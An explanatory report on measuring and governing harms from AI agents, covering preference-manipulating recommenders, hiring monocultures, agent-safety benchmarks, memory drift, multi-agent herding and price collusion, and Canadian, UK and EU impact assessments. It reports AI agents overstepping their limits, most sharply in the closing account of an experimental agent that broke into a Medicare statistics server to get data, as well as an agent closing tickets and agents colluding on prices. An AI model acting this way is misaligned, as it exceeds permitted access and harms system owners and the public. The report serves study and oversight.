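Companies usually respond to changing data by retraining. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the population it produced gives the same model back. For a simple invented case, suppose that

actual default rate = 10% + half the predicted default rate.

A bank that predicts a rate of 10% observes 15%. It retrains, predicts 15% and observes 17.5%. After more rounds it settles at 20%, where the prediction matches the actual rate. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the error measure has a suitable shape and the population does not react too strongly to changes in the model. If each one-point increase in the prediction raised the actual rate by 1.5 points instead of 0.5, the predictions would keep climbing.

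The stable prediction in this example is accurate, but defaults are twice as common as they would be if the bank predicted no defaults. An auditor who checked only accuracy would approve the model.

Recommenders can change people's tastes in a similar way, which is why Chan and colleagues worried about training them on long-term engagement. A recommender trained this way earns more reward if it moves users toward tastes that are easier to satisfy, either because more content suits those tastes or because people who have them click more. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that such a system would do well on the usual engagement measures even if it had completely overwritten a user's preferences.

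Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users. They defined "natural" preference changes as those that would occur if a recommender showed items at random. Judged by distance from those changes, the system trained for long-term engagement scored 35% worse than one trained to get the next click. The next-click system scored 40% worse than one penalised for manipulating preferences. The simulation shows that the incentive exists, but at the time nobody had measured how much manipulation happens in practice. Manipulation is hard to measure because a recommender whose predictions improve may have learned about its users or may have changed them, as *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) explains.

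### Rejection by every employer at once

*Outcome homogenisation* means that the same people get the same result from many different decision-makers. Suppose three employers each reject 20% of applicants. If they decide independently,

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008,

so 0.8% of applicants get three rejections. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) describes the opposite extreme, in which every company uses the same system and the same criteria. All three then reject the same people, and the figure is 20%. Each employer's own rejection rate is 20% in both cases, so an audit of one employer cannot detect the difference.

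In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in real decisions by pymetrics, the company in Singapore's 2020 case study. Applicants play online games, and a model for each job decides whether to recommend them. The data cover about 3.4 million people who applied to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendations, more than expected by chance. In a simulation, applicants had to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of universal rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

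Combining decisions across positions can also hide a disparity. Overall, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, which easily passes the four-fifths rule. But when positions were assessed individually, about 11% showed adverse impact on Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

The level of agreement between employers that should raise suspicion depends on how much agreement one expects from independent employers, as Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. The 0.8% figure assumes that every applicant is equally likely to be rejected. If half of the applicants had a 40% chance of rejection at each employer and the other half had no chance of rejection, each employer would still reject 20%, but 3.2% of applicants would get three rejections.

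Some of the excess that Bommasani and colleagues found may therefore come from applicants who suited few of the jobs. They partly address this by reporting that when they ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52. They also point to an earlier study of invented résumés, in which rejections by 108 large firms looked independent. That study is weaker support because its researchers had made the résumés about equally appealing.

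### Tests of long tasks

The pymetrics models only scored applicants. For agents that use tools, the most developed work is on single long tasks. *AgentDoG2* (2026), the successor to the Shanghai laboratory's model for flagging unsafe agents, comes with a test of 1,000 records of agents at work. The records average 49 tool calls each, compared with 1.5 to 7 in the earlier tests it lists. Many of the added risks appear only in long tasks. For example, an agent may reuse a permission that has lapsed, treat an unverified claim in its own notes as an approval, or forget to revoke temporary access. The list of harms, by contrast, has grown only from ten to eleven since January.

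The test measures how well a model judges whether a finished record is safe or unsafe. The table gives the percentage of records that three general-purpose models judged correctly.

| Model | R-Judge (about 2 tool calls) | ATBench (about 3) | ATBench-Pro (about 49) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 94.9 | 78.0 | 62.7 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 91.7 | 59.2 | 76.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.4 | 66.1 | 82.2 |

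GPT-6.1-Sol gets much worse as the records get longer, but the other two do better on the longest records than on ATBench, so length alone doesn't explain the difficulty. About 60% of the long records are safe, so a judge that approved everything would score almost as well as GPT-6.1-Sol. GPT-6.1-Sol's other scores imply that it caught nearly every unsafe record but also flagged about three in five safe ones. A company using it as a monitor would have to investigate many false alarms.

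The researchers made these records by taking real, harmless workflows, inserting a risk and simulating the rest. They define a record as unsafe if at least one step is unsafe. The judge can use everything that happened earlier to decide whether a step is acceptable, so the definition covers the forgotten payroll access. It does not cover harm made up entirely of acceptable steps, such as a hundred small, individually defensible choices that all favour the same supplier.

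### Memory and months of use

An agent that works with the same people for months usually relies on memory, and bad memories can affect what it does. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) compared tool calls in the same scenario when the agent had no memory, neutral memories or biased ones, with five trials of each. The measure was

drift = rate of worse tool calls with biased memories − rate with neutral memories.

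Subtracting the neutral rate makes sense because any extra text can distract a model. Every model drifted, even when only a small fraction of the memories it retrieved were biased. But the researchers planted the biased memories, and each trial had one tool call per condition. The study therefore shows what such memories do, but not how often they build up in ordinary use.

Evidence from real use is thinner:

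- *ContextEcho* (2026) collected 57 long coding sessions from 29 people and found that models lose their usual manner as a session goes on. One short reminder exchange restored it. The main results rest on a single session, and they concern tone and format, which may have little to do with harm.
- *MultiSessionCollab* (2026) had people work with an agent over three sessions. Memory made the collaboration better, but the study measured quality and did not look for harm.
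- *Agent Drift* (2026) gives the most alarming figures, a 42% fall in task success and 3.2 times as much human intervention. These are projections from a simulation, and nobody has observed them in working agents.

None of these studies followed an agent and the same people for months to see whether they ended up worse off. Anthropic's vending agent is still one of the better examples of gradual change, but the harm there was to the company. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar gap in mental health, where general-purpose assistants collect sensitive information from people who never set out to use them for support. By the time a study that long finished, the provider would probably have replaced the model.

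### Agents that react to each other

It is much quicker to study many agents at once, because researchers can simulate them. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated a well-known experiment on musical taste with 168,480 agents built on 13 models. Each agent chose four of 48 newly generated songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. In some groups, agents could see how many recommendations each song already had. The researchers compared each song's share of recommendations in those groups (*p*) with its share when agents chose independently (*q*):

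divergence = sum over all songs of *p* × log(*p*/*q*).

A larger divergence means that the agents' choices reflect more of what others chose before them. The divergence averaged about nine times the human level when agents could see the counts, and about four times when the songs also appeared in order of popularity. For every model, the first 30 agents' choices in the ordered lists predicted a song's later success better than its independent appeal did. The human comparison is rough because people in the original experiment listened to different songs and chose which to download. More intelligent models were less prone to herding, and GPT-5 came close to the human level in the ordered lists.

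Ross, So and colleagues (2026) seem to find the reverse in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They asked seven models to trade in 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each trade that the gap between price and true value explained. What was left over was correlated between models, and more strongly between more capable ones. This matters because independent errors cancel out in a large market and shared ones don't. For *N* agents whose leftover behaviour has variance σ² and average correlation ρ,

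variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ².

Adding agents shrinks only the part of the variance that is divided by *N*. Ross and colleagues estimated the variance of a single model at 0.021 and the floor, ρσ², at 0.010. A hundred independent agents would bring the variance down to about 0.0002, but a hundred agents correlated this strongly would leave it just above 0.010.

In a simulated market, this similarity helped as long as the agents had accurate information. The price stayed closer to the true value as language models replaced more of the random traders. In another test, every agent received the same eight comments each round, each with the claim that the stated value was 25–30% too high. With only language models trading, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline. The comments also included advice to trade on the lower estimate, so the result partly measures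 how readily the agents follow bad advice. Each condition had only three runs.

The two studies are compatible, because Hashemi and colleagues measured copying while Ross and colleagues measured how similarly models decide when they act separately. A better model may copy less and still make the same mistake as every other good model. An organisation that stops its agents from seeing each other's choices would therefore fix only part of the problem.

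Simulations of markets with AI agents have produced opposite results on prices. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents that could talk to each other raised prices together without being told to. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), sellers undercut each other until they were selling below cost. Small differences in set-up may explain much of this contrast. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026) re-examined an apparently strong result for a protective rule in a simulated market and found that it depended largely on the software around the models. These experiments help identify what could go wrong, but they can't yet be used to predict how often it will.

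### Monitoring after deployment

Monitoring real agents should settle some of these questions, but a company can monitor only its own agents. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, concludes that no single firm's records can show whether agents herd, collude or fail together. Few researchers have observed agents trading with each other in a live market. Reading the agents' written reasoning is not enough either. In one experiment the survey describes, the model whose stated reasoning best matched its behaviour still kept prices above the competitive level.

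Records from one agent can at least help assess drift. *Springdrift* (2026) reports a 23-day run of a single agent, with logs detailed enough to reconstruct its decisions afterwards. The paper reasonably describes its evidence as limited, since it covers only one agent.

The pymetrics study is the best model so far for assessing harms that build up across companies. It was possible because one supplier held the records of 156 employers and could recognise the same applicant at several of them. A language model provider also serves many employers, but it may be unable to tell when two requests concern the same person, and enabling it to do so would create a privacy problem.

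### Which of the older models transfer

Outcome homogenisation transfers best, because measuring it requires only the decisions that several organisations made about the same people, whether an agent or a scoring program made them. The pymetrics models always gave the same answer to the same input, but an agent's answers vary, so a tester needs repeated runs, as in a name audit. This variation also gives borderline applicants a little protection. Employers can't rely on choosing different suppliers to avoid homogenised outcomes, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models make similar mistakes, especially the more accurate ones.

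The delayed-impact model works for an agent that makes one kind of decision, such as whether to approve a loan, when someone records the later result. Liu and colleagues assumed a single yes-or-no decision, known chances of repayment and no effect on people the bank refuses, though they show how to add such an effect. The single-decision assumption is a bigger obstacle, because an agent may also set the loan amount, ask for more documents and decide when to send a reminder, and each of these can affect whether the borrower repays. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) shows how to build limits on later harm into a model, but the method needs a measure of that harm for each person. A lender can get this measure from credit records, but a company whose agent answers email usually can't get one.

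Performative prediction has a more basic problem. Perdomo and colleagues assume that using the same model at two different times produces the same population. This assumption fails for an agent whose memory has drifted, and other agents may also have adapted to it in the meantime. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) addresses part of this problem by extending the theory to language models that learn from their own output, but it still focuses on repeated training. The theory fits best if the provider freezes the agent's memory and tools between updates.

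Carroll and colleagues' method depends on a long record of what users chose when a recommender offered them several items. When a personal agent picks and buys a user's groceries, the purchases reflect the agent's choices and provide little evidence of the user's tastes. An assessor would have to ask users regularly what they want, or have the agent occasionally offer them a real choice and record what they pick.

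## Whether an impact assessment before deployment can cover an open-ended agent

An impact assessment mostly happens before deployment, but much of the harm that builds up over months appears only once an agent is in use. An owner can reasonably be expected to forecast what a program that sorts applications will do, but forecasting what an agent will do means describing steps the agent will later choose for itself.

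Canada offers the best test of whether an impact assessment before deployment can cover an open-ended agent. Its federal departments answer a fixed list of questions, publish their answers, and must adopt safeguards that depend on how those answers score.

### How Canada scores a system

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation.

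| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total risk | 65 | 169 |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| Total mitigation | 41 | 77 |

Questions about data account for almost a third of the risk points, slightly more than questions about the impact on people. This weighting suits a system that scores people from their records.

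The risk points add up to a raw score. If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it may deduct 15% from that score. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level:

- Level I (little or no impact): up to 25%
- Level II (moderate): 26–50%
- Level III (high): 51–75%
- Level IV (very high): 76% or more

Suppose a system has a raw score of 90, which is 53% of the maximum and therefore Level III. The deduction requires at least 0.8 × 77 = 61.6 mitigation points. A system with 61 points stays at Level III, but one more point lowers its score to 90 × 0.85 = 76.5, or 45% of the maximum, which is Level II.

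A single mitigation point can therefore change which safeguards apply. The directive behind the tool has required a person to make the final decision at Level III but not at Level II. World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* warns that errors in such scores, or misreadings of them, can create further risks.

Canadian departments complete the assessment questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production. They must also update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functionality or scope changes. It is therefore a little unfair to call the assessment a one-off exercise, but the impact level that sets the safeguards at launch depends on what the department can foresee by then.

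Under the assessment's instructions, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. A team that doesn't know whether it could reverse its agent's actions would therefore record them as reversible. A few questions allow "unsure" or "unknown" as an answer, but most do not, so an agent will tend to look safer when the department knows less about it.

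### Two published assessments

Both of the following assessments used an earlier version of the questionnaire, with somewhat different questions.

Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* cover a prototype assistant for clearing a backlog of public servants' pay cases. The assistant looks up account details, compares them with official procedures and recommends what to do, and a pay officer decides. At the design stage, the assistant ran on synthetic data. Its raw score was 54, which the deduction reduced to 46, and it was rated Level II.

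The second system comes closer to acting. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a model that predicts whether recalculating an old unemployment insurance claim would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. About 300,000 recalculations arise each year, and the department can close those that the model predicts would leave the benefit unchanged. The system scored 30 points, which put it at Level I, so the department did not have to arrange a peer review or notify claimants.

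The department acknowledged that, in the worst case, the model would classify somebody who was owed more money as needing no change. It still rated the effect on people's economic interests as "little to no impact", because the model was right about unchanged claims 90% of the time. If this means one in ten closed files should have stayed open, 100,000 closed files would include 10,000 mistakes, though some of those would be overpayments that the claimant kept. If it means the model finds 90% of the unchanged claims, the figure doesn't show how many files the department closes wrongly.

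As safeguards, staff check some closed files at random and recalculate a claim if the claimant inquires. But a claimant who never hears about the closure has little reason to inquire.

### Giving the assistant power to act

Suppose the pay assistant could also send letters to public servants and close their cases. The table lists the points it received in the published assessment and shows what would probably happen to its answers.

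| Question | Answer for the assistant that only advises | Answer once it can act | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is automation full or partial? | Partial (2 points) | Full, if closing a case decides it | Probably rises |
| Does it make judgements? | Yes (4) | Yes | None |
| Are the impacts reversible? | Likely reversible (2) | Possibly difficult to reverse | May rise slightly |
| How long do they last? | Briefly (1) | Possibly months, if nobody notices a wrongly closed case | May rise slightly |
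| What is the effect on economic interests? | Little or none (1) | Possibly moderate | May rise slightly |
| Does it use personal information? | Yes (4) | Yes | None |
| Does it interface with other IT systems? | Yes (4) | Yes | None |

In the last row, giving the assistant the power to change records in other systems adds nothing to its score, because it already had four points for connecting to them. An agent that can read one database gets the same four points as one that can write to fifty.

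The questions in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) don't close this gap. A department can tick a box for systems that automate workflows, which it had already ticked for the pay assistant, but it doesn't have to list an agent's tools or what each one may do. One question covers granting and revoking "access permission to the system", but this seems to mean who may use the system, not what the system may access. The department would have to describe the new powers in its free-text answers, which the public could read, but these descriptions add no points to the score.

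If the current weights resemble the old ones, the new powers would probably add fewer than ten points. The invented system with 62 mitigation points could rise from a raw score of 90 to 99 and stay at Level II, where a system may issue decisions without direct human involvement. A department could therefore give its assistant the power to close cases, redo the assessment as the rules require, and find that it needs no new safeguards.

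A department that answered thoughtfully could still arrive at a much higher score, because the questions about impact are broad enough to cover almost anything an agent does. But the assessor has to work out the consequences of each tool without being prompted to list the tools. Adding an inventory like the one Nannini and colleagues recommend would be a simple improvement, with points for each tool that can change a record, contact a person or do something nobody can undo.

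### Decisions and the steps around them

An assessment is required only if there is an *administrative decision*, one that could affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* interprets this broadly, covering a system even if it only writes a summary for the officer who decides, or makes one decision in a series.

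This breadth avoids the familiar excuse that a person makes the final decision. *When is a decision automated* describes how governments use it to defend their tools, as happened with a British visa algorithm. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the risk assessment system did not make the decision either, but thousands of families went into debt.

Still, an agent's work consists of many small steps, and the scope guide excludes some of them. In this invented example, an agent handles an application for a housing benefit:

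1. It checks that the applicant has filled in every required field. This is clerical work, which the guide places out of scope.
2. It emails the applicant to ask for a missing payslip. An automatic email triggered by set keywords is out of scope, but the position is less clear for an email that the agent decides to write.
3. It judges that the payslip is not good enough. This is an assessment of a client, so it is in scope.
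4. It closes the file after 30 days without a reply. A system that applies a clear rule from the legislation is out of scope, but here the department chose the 30 days itself, and closing the file ends the claim.

The third step alone brings the whole system within the directive. But the assessor then has to describe "the decision", and will naturally describe the approval or refusal of the benefit. That description leaves out an applicant who loses the benefit because they never saw the email, since no one refused it.

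An agent that is not used in formal decisions may need no assessment. A department could use one to sort its mail, arrange meetings and update contact details, and it could still do real damage, like the calendar agent that told colleagues about a medical appointment. The government encourages departments to follow the directive voluntarily in such cases, and other privacy and security rules still apply. The directive does not cover some bodies, including the Canada Revenue Agency.

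### Canada's guide to agents

In 2026 Canada published separate advice that deals with much of what the questionnaire leaves out. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes four levels of autonomy, using the example of arranging a meeting:

- *Assistive:* the software suggests times, and a person picks one and sends the invitations.
- *Semi-autonomous:* it proposes a time and drafts an invitation for approval.
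- *High autonomy:* it schedules the meeting from a general instruction, records what it did and tells the user.
- *Adaptive autonomy:* it watches for changes in people's availability and reschedules within set limits.

The pay assistant is assistive on this scale. If it could send letters and close cases by itself, it would move to high autonomy, and that change is a much clearer signal than a few extra points.

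The guide adds two principles to the government's existing ones for generative AI. *Bounded autonomy* means an agent has tight limits on its data, tools, permissions and scope, and users can see a short list of what it can and cannot do. *Recoverability* means people can pause or stop the agent and quickly return to a safe state. The agent's actions go into a log it cannot alter. A person should confirm any action that changes a record, spends money or sends something, unless the expected impact is demonstrably low and the action is trivial to reverse.

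One of the guide's case studies resembles the pay assistant. An agent drafts replies to clients and routes their requests. During a busy period it starts closing requests after drafting replies, because some actions in the ticketing software automatically mark a request as resolved. In the well-run version, the department has already set the agent to "draft only" and built an alarm for attempts to close requests. The alarm goes off, and staff reopen the affected requests.

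The guide presents this as a success, and it is one for recoverability. It is less successful as an example of bounded autonomy, because the agent triggered closures even though it was supposed to have no way of changing a request's status. Whoever listed its permissions had apparently not considered how the ticketing software would respond to its actions. A pre-deployment assessment based on that list would have contained the same mistake, so the alarm and the tested way of reopening requests mattered more than the assessment.

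Departments should reassess an agent if its tools, data sources, permissions or scope change, or if the relevant law or policy does. This list is more useful than the directive's "functionality or scope" because an engineer can usually identify the day an agent received a new tool. It works less well for an agent whose memory gradually fills up, since none of the listed items has changed. For gradual change, the guide relies on spot checks and on occasionally comparing the agent's results with those of experts doing the same tasks by hand.

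The guide also tells departments to consider agents only when the intended outcomes are clearly defined, decision boundaries are explicit, and the departments can test and monitor the risks. An open-ended agent can hardly meet these conditions. In effect, Canada is asking departments to narrow such an agent until somebody can assess it. That is sensible for a government but does not much help a company whose product is a general-purpose assistant.

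### Broad purposes and excess data

A *data protection impact assessment* starts instead from an organisation's purpose for using personal information. The organisation describes that use, explains why it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks to people and how it will reduce them. UK law requires one if the use is likely to create a high risk.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published a report on agents in January 2026. A&O Shearman's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications* notes that the report is not formal guidance. The report's chapter *Data protection and privacy risks* identifies two problems that bear directly on open-ended agents.

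Organisations may define an agent's purpose so broadly that it covers anything the agent might do. Suppose a landlord's agent has the purpose of "managing our properties". Almost any information about a tenant could help with that, including bank statements and messages to neighbours. If the purpose is "arranging repairs", the agent needs an address, a description of the fault and a time when somebody is home. Only the narrower purpose gives an assessor something to compare the agent's behaviour with.

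Excess data is the other problem. Some of the people the ICO consulted wanted users to expand an agent's access to data gradually, as it proves reliable. Others preferred to give agents plenty of context from the start, because they perform better with it. The regulator thinks an organisation must not give an agent information merely because it might be useful later. Even narrow access may reveal more than intended, since an agent that arranges repairs could infer a disability from a request for a ramp. Health information has extra legal protection, so the assessment has to cover what an agent could infer as well as what it receives.

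Lewis Silkin's *ICO tech futures report* (2026) advises organisations to update their assessment templates to cover the agent's autonomy, its wider access, inferences about sensitive characteristics and any human involvement, and to set a specific purpose for each use of data. The landlord should be able to do this, but the ICO expects difficulty where employees experiment with agents, or where software creates an agent for one task and deletes it minutes later. Since nobody will write an assessment for each of these, an organisation could instead assess the most that any temporary agent may access and do, and block everything else.

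The data protection assessment covers more people than Canada's questionnaire, because it includes anyone whose information an agent uses, not only clients. But it covers fewer kinds of harm. The ICO's report left out job losses, environmental damage, effects on competition, and collective disempowerment, which was among the main worries of Chan and colleagues.

### The fundamental rights assessment in the EU

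Article 27 of the EU AI Act creates a third kind of assessment, which will become compulsory in December 2027 along with the Act's other high-risk duties. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to assess creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that uses an AI agent for recruitment does not have to carry one out, even though recruitment is a high-risk use.

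Before first using a high-risk system, the deployer has to describe:

- the process in which it will use the system, in line with the provider's intended purpose
- how long and how often it will use the system
- the categories of people whom the use is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those people
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what it will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain.

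The deployer sends the results to a regulator and must update the assessment if any of these elements changes. In similar cases, the deployer may rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the provider. This saves work but risks the portability trap when the system is an agent, because two deployers may use the same product with very different tools.

The table compares the three assessments.

| | Canada's algorithmic assessment | UK data protection assessment | EU fundamental rights assessment |
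|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | An administrative decision | A purpose for using personal information | A high-risk use within the provider's intended purpose |
| Who carries it out | Most federal departments | The organisation responsible for the data | Public bodies and some companies |
| Whose interests it covers | Mainly clients and affected communities | People whose information the system uses | Categories of people likely to be affected |
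| When to update it | On a schedule, and when functionality or scope changes | When the risk changes | When a described element changes |
| Main gap for an agent | No score for tools or permissions | Harm that does not involve personal information | Uses outside the high-risk list, and most private employers |

All three require someone to specify a decision, a purpose or a use in advance. The EU assessment is perhaps the easiest to adapt to agents, because it requires a plan for when things go wrong and asks for categories of people instead of named groups of clients. It has no scoring system, so a deployer cannot reach a lower level by collecting points, but a regulator will find it harder to compare two deployers' answers.

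### Do assessors define impacts to suit themselves?

Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, argue that an "impact" is something an assessor chooses to measure in place of the harm a person suffers. The choice reflects who took part in making it. If the people who might get hurt had no part in it, an organisation can do well on every impact it measures while the harms continue.

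In the unemployment insurance assessment, the department's answer on economic interests is about the model's accuracy, although a claimant whose benefit is underpaid loses money. Its answer on well-being is about officers having more time for cases that matter. Neither answer is dishonest, but both describe the system from the department's point of view. The pay assistant's assessors reported a "moderate" impact on well-being because pay officers would enjoy their work more. This impact added a point to the risk score even though it was a benefit.

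Andrew Selbst, who also led the work on the five traps, is more concerned with incentives. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), he argues that regulators must rely on companies' cooperation because only they know enough about their systems. Companies want to make money and avoid liability, so they are likely to turn an assessment into a compliance exercise. He doubts assessments will do much in the short term to make companies consider social effects early.

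One of several replies comes from Selbst himself, who thinks assessments also serve to leave a record that regulators can learn from, even if companies comply imperfectly. Canada's published forms support this view. The department answered that its unemployment insurance model interfaces with other IT systems, and also that the model's information stays in a closed system with no connections to any other. These answers can hardly both be right, and an outsider could find the contradiction only because the department had to publish them.

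Fixed questions also limit an assessor's freedom. A department may rate the economic impact as minimal, but it can't skip the question as it could in a report with no set format. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* also confirms that systems at Level II and above need a peer review. But the department's own answers determine the level, so a department that underestimates its system's impact can end up at Level I, where no reviewer will point out the error.

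Metcalf and colleagues want to keep assessments but have affected people help decide what counts as an impact. Canada has moved somewhat in this direction. Its departments must now say whether they consulted the clients whom the system will affect most and explain why if they did not, but they can still go ahead without consulting them.

Open-ended agents make the criticism more serious. The more a system might do, the more freedom an assessor has in choosing what to evaluate, and the rule that unknown answers get the lowest score rewards a narrow choice. Canada could reverse that rule for the second assessment, the one before production. A department that could not say whether its agent's actions were reversible would then get the highest score for that question, giving it a good reason to find out or to remove the tool. The first assessment could keep the present rule, because a team that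 has barely started cannot be expected to know everything.

AIGS Canada's *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) goes further and calls for continuous monitoring and mandatory *safety cases*, like those in nuclear power and aviation. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It puts the burden of proof on the department, so an unknown counts against the system. Preparing one for an assistant that sorts mail would be a lot of work, so the requirement probably makes sense only at the higher impact levels.

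### Does autonomy make assessment harder?

Mostly it does, because a forecast covers less of what the system will eventually do. An assessor can test the agent beforehand, for instance by running it on copies of old pay cases while intercepting its letters, but rare mistakes easily escape such a test. Suppose the agent does something seriously harmful in one case out of 1,000. The chance that a test of *n* cases shows no example is

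0.999ⁿ,

which is 37% for 1,000 cases and 5% for 3,000. At 300,000 cases a year, the volume of the unemployment insurance recalculations, the same agent would cause about 300 such incidents annually. The arithmetic is the same for a simple program, but an agent has more kinds of rare mistake to make, and a new tool or an updated model can make the old test results useless.

In other ways an agent is easier to assess than a human office. An assessor can have an agent process 3,000 copies of last year's files overnight, then change one instruction and run the test again, which would be impossible with a clerk. An agent's permissions are also written down, unlike a clerk's informal habits, and a good log shows every action it took. The ICO imagines agents that help privacy officers by scanning an organisation for new or risky uses of data. Such an agent could promptly detect that somebody had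 connected the pay assistant to a new database, when the next scheduled review might be months away. It could also be wrong, and the organisation would have to assess it too.

Autonomy therefore makes the written forecast less reliable but makes testing and record-keeping easier. An organisation benefits from the easier testing and record-keeping only if it keeps the agent's permissions fixed long enough for test results to be informative.

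### People nobody could name in advance

Open-ended agents complicate consultation more than any other part of an assessment. Canada's questions are about clients and communities, whom a department can usually identify because they applied for something. The volunteer whom a coding agent attacked and the gym member who lost a place on a waiting list were not clients of the people deploying the agents, so no assessor could have known to consult them beforehand.

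An assessor can still identify the positions such people would be in. The EU's requirement to list categories of people helps, and a list of the agent's tools makes those categories easier to fill in, because the assessor can ask whom each tool affects. For the pay assistant, a tool that sends letters reaches the public servant, but also whoever now lives at an old address. A tool that closes cases affects a former spouse whose support payments depend on the salary being right. Neither the new resident nor the former spouse is a user or has a pay case, and an assessor who thought only about the decision would have missed them both.

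The department could then consult people who can speak for those positions, such as unions, tenants' groups or an ombudsman's staff, who know which letters go astray. Canada's questionnaire already lists bargaining agents, non-governmental organisations and the general public as possible consultees, and the pay assistant's team planned to involve the unions. Representatives will miss things, and some categories, such as people living at somebody's old address, have no association to speak for them.

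For an agent that can browse the web and write to anyone, the categories of affected people become so wide that consulting them means little. The only complete list of the people the agent reached is its log, which does not exist until the agent has acted. The organisation could use that log to contact a sample of outsiders every month and ask whether the agent had caused them any trouble. It could also put its own name and a working address for complaints in every message the agent sends, so that people can complain without waiting to be sampled.

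## Who is responsible for what an agent does

A working address for complaints is useful only if someone has to answer them. When an agent harms a stranger, the user can say they never asked for the harmful step, the deployer can say the model chose it, and the provider can say it supplied only a general-purpose model, and all three may be telling the truth. Philosophers and social scientists wrote about this problem long before language models could use tools, but they disagree about what causes it and therefore about what would help.

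### Four accounts from before AI agents

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described the problem of *many hands* in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). When many people contribute to a product, no single contribution may seem large enough to justify blame. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Its software had faults, and its manufacturer had left out the hardware safety locks of earlier models and was slow to believe the hospitals' reports. On this account, several people are usually responsible, and each can blame the others.

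In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people can be responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour. A machine that keeps learning changes its behaviour after it leaves the factory, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict it. Matthias concluded that when such a machine causes harm, there can be a *responsibility gap*, in which it would be unfair to hold any person responsible. The weakest step in this argument is the first, that responsibility requires prediction. A driver who falls asleep cannot predict which car they will hit, but they are still responsible for driving while exhausted.

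Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci think that several different things can go missing. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), they distinguish gaps in:

- *Culpability:* nobody deserves blame or punishment, because nobody intended the harm or could reasonably have foreseen it.
- *Moral accountability:* the people involved cannot explain to those affected why the system did what it did.
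- *Public accountability:* institutions cannot give the public a proper account of their decisions.
- *Active responsibility:* the people who build and use the system do not recognise, or do not care about, their duty to prevent harm.

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can absorb the blame despite having had little power to prevent the failure. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room showed only that a valve had received the signal to close, but the valve had stuck open. The operators assumed it was closed, and much of the blame fell on them.

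### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics website run by Services Australia, which administers the country's public health insurance, Medicare. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the model was experimental, was not intended for release and lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's products. Its task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. It was supposed to use published statistics but had difficulty finding them.

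After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent discovered that it could run commands on the Medicare server through the public reporting page without a password. It read internal files and settings and wrote a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed anyone's medical records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs much of what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The table adds dates from press reports and uses Australian time.

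| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the website (18 June in the United States) |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach internally |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | The agency's security staff find the email in their daily check of the inbox |
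| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability and reports it to the national cyber security authorities |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |

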